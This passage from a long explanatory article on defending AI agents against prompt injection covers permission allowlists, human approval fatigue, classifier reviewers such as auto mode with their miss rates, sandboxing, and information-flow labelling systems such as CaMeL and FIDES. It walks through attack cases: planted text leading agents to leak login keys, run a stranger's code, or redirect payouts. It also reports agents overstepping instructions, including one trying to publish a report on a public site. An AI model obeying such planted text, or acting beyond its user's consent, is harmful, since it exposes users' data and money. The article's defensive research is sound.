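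ScopeGate also cannot determine whether anyone wanted a call that it permits. An attacker might obtain a refund below the ceiling for a verified customer who never returned the goods. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so several small refunds could add up to a large loss. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which each call looks harmless but the sequence is unsafe.

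### Why shell commands resist allowlists

The payout tool has one field for the account, and its possible values can be listed. A command-line tool accepts a string that can start any program, which may start others. An operator can allow a few exact commands, but a coding agent constantly needs new ones, so operators write broader rules, such as one that allows any Python script and therefore anything a script can do.

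According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands by June 2026. The company found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had nearly as broad rules for programs such as Python.

Allowing even one exact command can be unsafe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a project file. Those instructions delete a folder of build output in one project, but the source code and its history in another. Because the command is the same in both projects, a rule that checks only its text cannot allow it in the first and block it in the second.

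Some sensible rules have no equivalent in permission settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. A developer can write "never commit secrets" there, but Claude Code's permission patterns do not inspect what a file contains, so the rule works only if the model follows it.

### ClawGuard: writing the rules from the user's request

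An operator's fixed policy has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it is often broader than any single task needs. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to narrow the policy for each request. Before the agent calls any tool, its model reads the user's request and drafts rules about commands, files and network destinations. The user can edit the draft before confirming it. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. If the user does not answer in time, ClawGuard blocks the call.

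In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize some blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The task's rules allow the blog's address, the folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing, but forbid shell commands. One of the posts contains planted text, and the agent proposes a shell command that would send the user's private login key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks it under both the task's ban on shell commands and a base rule that protects stored keys. The operator sets the base rules, and the task's rules cannot override them.

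Mellafe Zuvic would reject this policy because a model drafted it. Zhao and colleagues answer that the model has seen only the user's request when it drafts the policy, so outside text cannot have influenced it. That holds only if the model has not yet received tool descriptions from outsiders, because those can also contain planted text. The draft may also contain ordinary mistakes that the user has to notice.

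Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on the agent OpenClaw with five models. On three benchmarks that planted text in web pages and local files, the undefended models already stopped at least 92.78% of attacks. The researchers describe ClawGuard's protection on these benchmarks as perfect, but their detailed results include a 0.92% attack success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 on one of them.

ClawGuard made more difference when the planted text came through MCP tools or *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five models. GPT-5.4 judged from a record of each run whether the attacker's goal was achieved. MELON and Task Shield are earlier defenses that look for calls unrelated to the user's task.

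| Benchmark | No defense | MELON | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (skills) | 34.3% | 30.5% | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| MCPTox (MCP tools) | 37.9% | 29.7% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench (MCP tools) | 23.4% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

ClawGuard's effect varied widely between models. On MCPSecurityBench, it reduced the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 68.9% to 12.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even without it. Fixed rules account for only part of the improvement on SkillInject, because ClawGuard also has another language model inspect each skill before its first use.

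The researchers automatically denied every call for which OpenClaw would have asked for a person's approval, which favored ClawGuard. A real user would approve some of those calls, so the rates in the table are probably too low for an agent with an impatient user.

Zhao and colleagues report that ClawGuard did not make agents less useful. Results are less encouraging for a related method, in which a model chooses an agent's permissions from a description of its task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) found that the classifier RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it created more risk by granting permissions it should have withheld. An agent that lacks a necessary permission has to ask the user for it or fail.

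### Asking a person

Unlike a fixed policy, a person can judge whether anyone wanted the action. The shop's owner would probably question a request to change the payout account, because owners know when they have changed banks. Approval is less useful when the approval prompt does not show what a command will do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but did not explain what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

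Frequent prompts also encourage people to stop reading them. In a study of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's August figure was 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the *plans* Claude Code showed them, so people apparently do push back when they can judge what they are shown. But approving a plan does not make every later call safe, because the agent may fill in an account number from an email it reads afterward.

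Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would notice and refuse a dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Paid testers in an artificial project had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so the 13.6% may understate how often developers would refuse. Lower stakes are a harder way to explain the drop during a session, which is consistent with people growing used to approving prompts.

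The same change happens more slowly in code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality and cannot rule out that the agents improved.

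Pressure to finish work may contribute to careless approvals as much as boredom does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may reflect fatigue and deadlines. Better approval prompts can reduce the damage. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a narrower set of resources, so a user who clicks without reading grants less access.

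### Asking another model

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is *auto mode*, in which a separate model reviews Claude Code's actions. Anthropic released it as a preview on 24 March 2026 and to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It is now the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, as *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains. A project's settings file cannot switch it on, which prevents a stranger's repository from determining how Claude Code reviews commands.

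Read-only tools and file edits inside the project run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision that favors blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again with more careful reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's explanations. This prevents text planted in an email from reaching it directly and a misled agent's explanations from influencing its decision. For the payout call, the classifier would receive the user's request to deal with the mail and a proposed change of account that the user never mentioned. Its instructions are to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized, which is a good reason to block the call.

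Anthropic acknowledges that, because of this separation, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent looked up or invented a job the user did not mention. The design also depends on correct labels, so outside text could mislead the classifier if it survived in a compaction summary that Claude Code labels as the user's.

Anthropic's March post gives these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
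|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With careful second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check prevents most of the needless interruptions but lets more of the dangerous actions through. An "overeager" action is one that exceeds the user's instructions without any attacker involved, so the 17% does not measure resistance to planted text. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not clearly agreed to overwrite the project's history.

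The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was much harsher. It used 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose target, scope or risk was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 115 of the agent's 142 unauthorized actions went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of the 115 were file edits that the classifier never reviews, but it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did review. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary work, but the results show that the classifier was poor at inferring consent from vague instructions.

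Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

The company also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That result gives little evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with approval switched off. The effect of review is easier to measure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI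 has since updated.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. An agent under an attacker's influence might instead keep trying until it finds a call that passes, so Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Running the command before approving it

Even a highly capable reviewer has the problem of the two build projects if it reads only the command. Wu and colleagues propose CAPER, a system that shows the reviewer what the command did. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off. It gives a model a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

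The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER and 71.6% with no approval step. CAPER blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, but the same reviewer blocked 61.8% without the report of effects, because it could only guess what the tool would do.

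In tests by Wu and colleagues, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm despite Claude Code's auto mode. They ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's model, so this figure is not the product's error rate. But a better model would receive the same command text, and the harm in these tasks was hidden elsewhere. That also explains how auto mode could catch 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, where the danger was visible in the prompt.

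CAPER took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, about as long as the reviewer took without the report. It handles only shell commands, and the tests did not include an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could write a tool that behaves well until CAPER has approved it. CAPER also needs the network to be off, because restoring a saved copy cannot recall a message that has already left the machine.

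### Limiting what the tool can reach

In July 2026, the research institute AI Now reported that popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could be led to run an attacker's code while checking untrusted software for security problems, despite the agents' safeguards. A sandbox is meant for cases like this, where every earlier check has wrongly let a call through.

File isolation restricts the folders a tool can read or change. An agent limited to one project's folder cannot open the user's private documents, whereas the connectors in LayerX's calendar test could. Network isolation restricts where the tool can connect. Wu and colleagues note that Codex's sandbox turns the network off by default, while Claude Code's sandbox allows connections only to approved domains.

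Credential isolation keeps passwords and access keys away from the tool. A program outside the sandbox can hold a key and add it only to requests the operator permits, so the tool can use a service but cannot copy the key. ClawGuard uses a simpler method, replacing keys it recognizes with placeholders before they reach the model or a tool.

Together, these limits can remove an agent's access to private data and its ability to send that data out, which are two conditions of the lethal trifecta. They apply no matter how the model responds to planted text.

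A sandbox still permits whatever the agent needs for its work, and an attacker can use the same permissions. An agent with write access to a project can delete the source code or add harmful code that a developer later runs outside the sandbox. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to without leaving the permitted workspace. Codex's automatic reviewer would not normally catch such actions, since by default it reviews only requests to go beyond the workspace.

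Permitted network connections are just as hard to judge. If an agent is allowed to connect to a code-hosting site, it can usually reach the attacker's pages there as well as its user's. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a sandbox that allowed that site for ordinary work would have let the report through.

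Tighter limits make the agent less useful. Without network access, for example, it cannot download a package the project needs. Anthropic's March post describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that running commands without approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Many users choose convenience. According to Anthropic's August post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

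Even a well-configured sandbox would not help the shop's payment agent. The agent has to reach the payment service and use the shop's credential, so the sandbox lets the payout call through. The call does not record whether the new account number came from the shop's owner or from a stranger's email.

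## How tracking the origin of data can restore the boundary

The shop could stop the false payout call by labelling the new account number as coming from an outsider's email. The harness would attach the label when the email arrived and keep it on the number through to the tool call. A check could then refuse the call because of the number's origin, even if the shop had no list of approved accounts. Security researchers call this method *information-flow control*. The software labels each piece of data by origin or secrecy, carries the labels through every operation, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go.

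### Rules for combining and checking labels

The method is much older than AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) described a mathematical framework that assigns each piece of data to a security class. The classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class that is at or above both. Much of the early work dealt with secrecy, but in 1977 Kenneth Biba applied similar reasoning to *integrity*, which for an agent depends on who could have influenced the data.

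Two integrity labels are enough for most purposes: T for trusted and U for untrusted. Their order is T ⊑ U, meaning that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. If software computes *z* from *x* and *y*, it gives *z* the label

ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>,

where ⊔ picks the higher of the two labels. Since T ⊔ U = U, a result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. A language model may use anything in its context, so a single untrusted sentence there makes its whole output untrusted.

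Another rule determines what each tool accepts. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write a tool call as *f*<sup>ℓ</sup>[*a*₁<sup>ℓ₁</sup>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub><sup>ℓn</sup>]. Here ℓ is the label on the decision to call the tool *f*, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the label on the argument *a*<sub>i</sub>. The operator sets a limit π<sub>f</sub> for the decision and a limit π<sub>i</sub> for each argument. The call runs only if

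ℓ ⊑ π<sub>f</sub> and ℓ<sub>i</sub> ⊑ π<sub>i</sub> for every *i*.

A command-line tool would require both the decision to call it and every argument to be based on trusted data. A messaging tool might require trusted data for the decision and the recipient but accept untrusted data for the message text, so that an agent can forward what a stranger wrote.

A secrecy label can list the people who may read a piece of data. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The agent may send data only to people on that data's list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that this rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, because planted text can still make the agent call a tool. The rule does limit what data an attacker can extract.

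In the design by Costa and colleagues, data that a tool writes to storage also has a label, and a later read returns the label with the data. The false account number that the supplier-payment agent saved on Monday would therefore still be labeled U on Friday, as long as the memory software kept the label with the note.

### The calendar attack with labels

In LayerX's test, a stranger's calendar entry led Claude to run the stranger's code. With labels, the same sequence ends differently:

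1. The user asks the agent to check the calendar and take care of what it finds. The request carries T.
2. The calendar connector returns the stranger's entry, which the harness labels U. The context now carries T ⊔ U = U.
3. The model follows the entry and proposes a command. Both the command and the decision to run it carry U.
4. The command tool accepts only T. Since U ⊑ T is false, the harness refuses the call.

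Even if an entry completely fools the model at the third step, the outcome doesn't change. The engineer who keeps maintenance jobs in a calendar could still have an agent run them. If the harness can establish that the engineer wrote the entries, they carry T and the command goes through.

But the engineer's calendar probably contains other people's invitations too, and one of them is enough to make the whole context untrusted. Suppose 5% of entries come from outsiders, independently of one another. Only about 36% of weeks with 20 entries would then contain no text from outsiders (0.95²⁰), so in most weeks an agent that read the whole calendar could not run the jobs.

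David C recommends a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". If the agent has privileges *P* and the party has *Q*, the agent keeps only the privileges in both, *P* ∩ *Q*. Outsiders have no access to a company's privileged tools, so an agent that reads their emails shouldn't have access either.

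The rule blocks the calendar attack, the attack through Tenet's false error report and the shop's payout call, but it also blocks much ordinary work. An agent that reads strangers' invitations to find a free hour could not book that hour, because strangers can't write bookings in the user's calendar. A coding agent that reads a public bug report could not change the code to fix the bug. To keep its privileges, an agent needs a way to use outside text without passing it to the model that plans its actions.

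### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
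|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
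| Dual LLM | A planning model refers to outside text by variable names, and a model without tools processes the text | Corrupt the value in a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on outside data | Corrupt data that the program passes on |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

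The last pattern covers cases where the user is malicious or has pasted in a stranger's text. The map-reduce pattern suits jobs such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still end up in the email, but its author could have done the same with a fake invoice.

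CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in March 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include some of CaMeL's authors, illustrate the pattern with a user who wants to email today's schedule to their boss. It would work as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside data. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has another model format the events, and emails the result to the boss.
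2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the events and stores them in a variable labelled U. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the events. A planted instruction may corrupt the text it produces, but this model can't call anything. Its output also carries U.
4. The interpreter checks the email call against the policy. The decision to send and the boss's address come from the program, so they carry T. The body carries U, which the policy accepts for this recipient, and the email goes out.

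A stranger who planted text in the calendar could make the boss receive a false schedule, but could not redirect the email or run a command, because the program contains no line that does either. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as isolating control flow (which steps happen) from data flow (what passes through them).

### When the next step depends on the text

In many jobs, the agent cannot plan everything in advance. Suppose a support engineer asks an agent to read a customer's ticket and run whichever of two scripts fits the problem. One script restarts a service, and the other restores yesterday's backup. The engineer wrote both, so either command is trusted. But the customer's words determine which one runs, and restoring the backup would erase today's work.

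A check on the arguments alone would allow this call. But the decision to make the call has its own label, ℓ, which is U because the model read the ticket before choosing. A tool that requires a trusted decision therefore blocks the call. This is safe, but the engineer still has to deal with the ticket. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL cannot handle the ticket either, because its plan cannot depend on what tools return while the agent works.

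FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the agent more choice. It also replaces untrusted text with variable names, but only where the text would otherwise change the context's label from T (trusted) to U (untrusted). In a list of emails, the planning model might see a verified sender address but only a variable name in place of the body. The agent can read the variable's contents if it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer use tools that require a trusted decision.

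The agent can avoid this by asking a separate model a question about the variable and restricting the form of the answer. For example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, and the separate model, which has no tools, answers yes or no. The planning model reads that answer. If it is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

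The planning model has now technically read untrusted data. FIDES therefore records the *type* of each value along with its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject untrusted free text. An attacker can't fit instructions into a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit of information, or into a choice among *n* options, which carries at most log₂ *n* bits.

Even a one-bit answer can do damage. With the two scripts, it decides whether the agent restores the backup. Restricting the answer makes the agent safe only if the user would accept the result of every answer on the list. A user might accept an unwanted calendar event but is much less likely to accept losing a day's work. The experiments by Costa and colleagues left out restricted answers because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them, so the results provide little evidence of how well they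 work in practice.

### What labels stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's goal. Excluding cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, they found 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. With label checks, both the ordinary agent and FIDES allowed none. Without the checks, FIDES allowed 21, because it could open a variable and act on the contents.

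The count of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels, and the researchers' labels were unusually good. AgentDojo does not label its data, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company does not have a list of the places attackers will choose. The count also excludes attacks that only changed some text, and actions that the policy allowed, such as sending certain Slack messages after reading untrusted data.

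The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent completes an average of 84% of tasks across the four areas, but 42% when it has to obey the labels. FIDES completes 50%. Many of its failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. Banking tasks often require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks depended on the content of data in this way, compared with 10% of the travel tasks.

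The travel failures came instead from GPT-4o, which often mishandled the variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the completion rate on those tasks from 41% to 68%. Across all tasks, FIDES with o1 completed 16% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably fail fewer tasks by mishandling variables, but it still couldn't complete the tasks that the policy rules out.

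CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues report a drop of up to 30% on AgentDojo for systems of this kind. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports a larger drop from its own tests of CaMeL. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 34% of tasks, compared with 71% for an undefended agent. With the newer Kimi K2.5, the figures were 43% and 90%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL with either model. Zhang and Lu were promoting a rival system and may not have found CaMeL's best settings, but the other results also show a drop.

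Some researchers try to recover the lost work by making labels spread less. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for the messages that influenced an answer, regenerates the answer from those alone, and gives it their label. Two systems from 2026, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry, also track influence more closely. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources affected a tool's sensitive arguments.

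These methods need extra computation. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, finds that running the model several times or reasoning through variables adds substantial delay. Some systems instead use a language model to judge the data flow. Their labels are then estimates, and an attacker may be able to influence the model that produces them.

### Asking a person to vouch for the data

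Kolluri and colleagues object that researchers usually measure the drawbacks of labels by comparing an agent that uses them and must work without help with an undefended agent that may do anything. Companies rarely let an undefended agent act freely. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for instance, asks the user to approve any tool call that does more than read. Labels can make many of these approvals unnecessary, since a call that satisfies the policy needs no further protection against planted text.

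They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it finishes without any. Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES in two ways. The planning model knows the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that does not violate the policies. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes the data's label from U to T.

Suppose an email lists ten jobs that each need a privileged tool. If the agent opens the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten jobs after that one approval.

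With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the share of tasks that each agent finished without any approval was:

- 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action;
- 35.5% for the same agent with labels;
- 50.1% for FIDES;
- 59.1% for Prudentia.

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Asking for fewer approvals may also help people make better decisions. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts.

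However, one endorsement can approve several actions, so a careless answer can do more harm. If a stranger added one of the ten jobs, a user who skims the email and endorses it approves that job along with the rest. Ten separate prompts would at least have shown the bad job on its own. The experiment could not measure this risk because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve the calls needed for legitimate tasks and stop those that came from an attack.

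Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were to upvote a post or add a comment, and neither required the agent to read what strangers had written. Answering a post would be harder because the agent would have to read it.

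### Letting a model decide what to trust

CaMeL struggles with instructions in outside data most clearly on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of 60 tasks. Its web pages and files often contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow to finish its task. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a friend the money in an account but keep enough for the electricity bill. The agent has to visit the electricity company's website and fill in a form to find the amount. An attacker has planted text on the same page that asks for the user's bank login.

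Zhang and Lu describe how two defenses failed this task. Under one, the agent handed over the login and never completed the transfer. The other detected the attack and removed the whole page, including the form. The agent then guessed that the bill was 100 when it was 156.90, and sent the friend too much.

Zhang and Lu's own system, ATrust, is designed to keep the form and drop the planted text. At first it trusts only the user's request. When a tool returns a result, a small model divides the result into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust discards the unrelated pieces and adds the rest to the trusted material, which it uses to help judge the next result. They trained the small model on 1,030 examples.

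The table shows results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. An attack counts as successful if it achieves the attacker's predefined goal. DRIFT limits the agent's tools and data and adjusts those limits during the task. AuthGraph compares where data came from with what the user authorized.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
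| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AuthGraph | 51.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, so its security has no practical value here. ATrust completed the most tasks but let more attacks through than the other defenses. Without attacks, it completed six more of the 60 tasks than the undefended agent, though with GPT-4o mini it completed one fewer. The results also hold for a newer model, Kimi K2.5, with which ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 11.7% to 1.3% and raised task completion under attack from 54.2% to 70.5%. ATrust uses 9% to 16% more tokens than an undefended agent.

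ATrust offers no guarantee, because a trained model decides what to admit. When Zhang and Lu used attacks adapted to the defense, the attack success rate with GPT-4o mini rose from 3.6% to as much as 12.1%. The defense also depends heavily on the model's training: 23.7% of attacks succeeded when they replaced the small model with GPT-4o mini, and 35.1% when they replaced it with the much larger Qwen3-Coder.

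A deeper problem is that relevance to the task doesn't show where text came from. ATrust assumes that planted instructions serve a separate goal and therefore look unrelated to the task. A request for a bank login in the middle of a money transfer fits that assumption. But a forged notice that gives a new account number for the rent is directly relevant to paying the rent, so it would probably enter the trusted material. Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of crude and task-aligned requests suggests that attackers have good reason to write such text.

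### Who assigns the labels, and what they miss

Even a system that enforces labels perfectly depends on someone to assign them. The harness can often work out a label from the source, for example by treating a company database as trusted and the public web as untrusted. Other cases take guesswork. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also consider running a document through an injection detector and labeling it as more trusted if it passes, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee.

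Label policies may not take much work to write, because they can be general. A per-call policy such as ScopeGate's needs the shop's actual account numbers, while a label policy can require only that the account number come from a trusted source. Kolluri and colleagues argue that two general policies cover most practical situations. One requires that the decision to act come from a trusted context, and the other lets data go only to people allowed to read it.

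Someone still has to decide which tools are consequential. For WASP, Kolluri and colleagues sorted 12 browser actions by hand. They left scrolling and opening a new tab unrestricted because they assumed attackers could not change what those actions do on the two sites. An operator would have to repeat that judgment for every connector a user installs, and mistakenly leaving even one harmful tool unrestricted would create a gap.

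CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all treat tools and their descriptions as trusted. They therefore don't protect against the attack in which a malicious server changed its tool description to steal WhatsApp messages. The attacker's text would become part of the planning model's trusted instructions, and every label after that would be wrong.

An agent's actions can also reveal secrets, even if it sends out no secret data. If an agent reads a private medical report and books a specialist only when the result is bad, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the report. FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing them would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which they judged too restrictive.

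Labels on tool calls also don't prevent a false answer when no tool runs. One malicious email can make the separate model return an empty summary, or one that leaves out the other messages. FIDES lets the summary through because it treats replies to the user as harmless. A stricter policy could require every part of a summary to be trusted, but then the agent could not summarize email from strangers. The agent could instead show the user the label with the answer. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people the labels and origin of data when an agent asks for approval, but they leave the design of the display to future work.

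## How these failures differ from conventional software bugs

Labels can stop the calendar attack without any change to the calendar, the model or the command tool. Security engineers normally respond to an attack by finding and fixing the faulty program. A comparison with four older attacks shows why that approach works badly here.

A *buffer overflow* happens when a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully can make the processor run it as code. In *SQL injection*, an application builds a database query by joining its own text to a visitor's text, and the database runs part of the visitor's text as a command. In *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, such as a bank. The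 browser attaches the login cookie automatically, so the bank treats the request as its customer's own. A *phishing* email deceives a person into doing something harmful, such as paying a false invoice.

| Failure | Does a component break its specification? | Is the input malformed? | Is the behavior repeatable? | Can a local patch remove the cause? | Is there a formal separation for a fix to enforce? |
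|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Yes, the program writes outside its memory area | Usually, it is too long | Mostly, though memory layouts can vary | Yes, a length check | Yes, between areas of memory |
| SQL injection | Yes, the application runs a query its developer never intended | Not always | Yes | Yes, a safer form of query | Yes, between a query and its values |
| CSRF | No, though the site lacks a check | No | Yes | Yes, a secret token in the site's forms | Yes, between one site's pages and another's |
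| Phishing email | No | No | No, it depends on the reader | No | Not in the reader's mind |
| Agent runs a command from a calendar entry | Not the calendar or command tool, but arguably the model | No | Only partly | Not in any one component | Not in the model, but the harness can add one |

The model's entry in the first column is debatable. OpenAI, for instance, publishes rules that give text from tools no authority of its own, so an OpenAI model that obeys a stranger's calendar entry breaks them. But the rules are a training goal, and nobody can check a model against them the way a programmer checks that a write stays inside its buffer. They also don't make clear what a model should do when its user tells it to take care of whatever the calendar contains.

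Cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a conventional web attack, also works with well-formed input and components that follow their rules. A forged request to a bank can be identical to a real one. Web developers can still prevent the attack by putting a secret, unpredictable token in the site's own forms and rejecting any request without it. The malicious page cannot read the token because browsers stop one site's pages from reading another's. An agent's context has no such separation between its sources unless someone adds labels.

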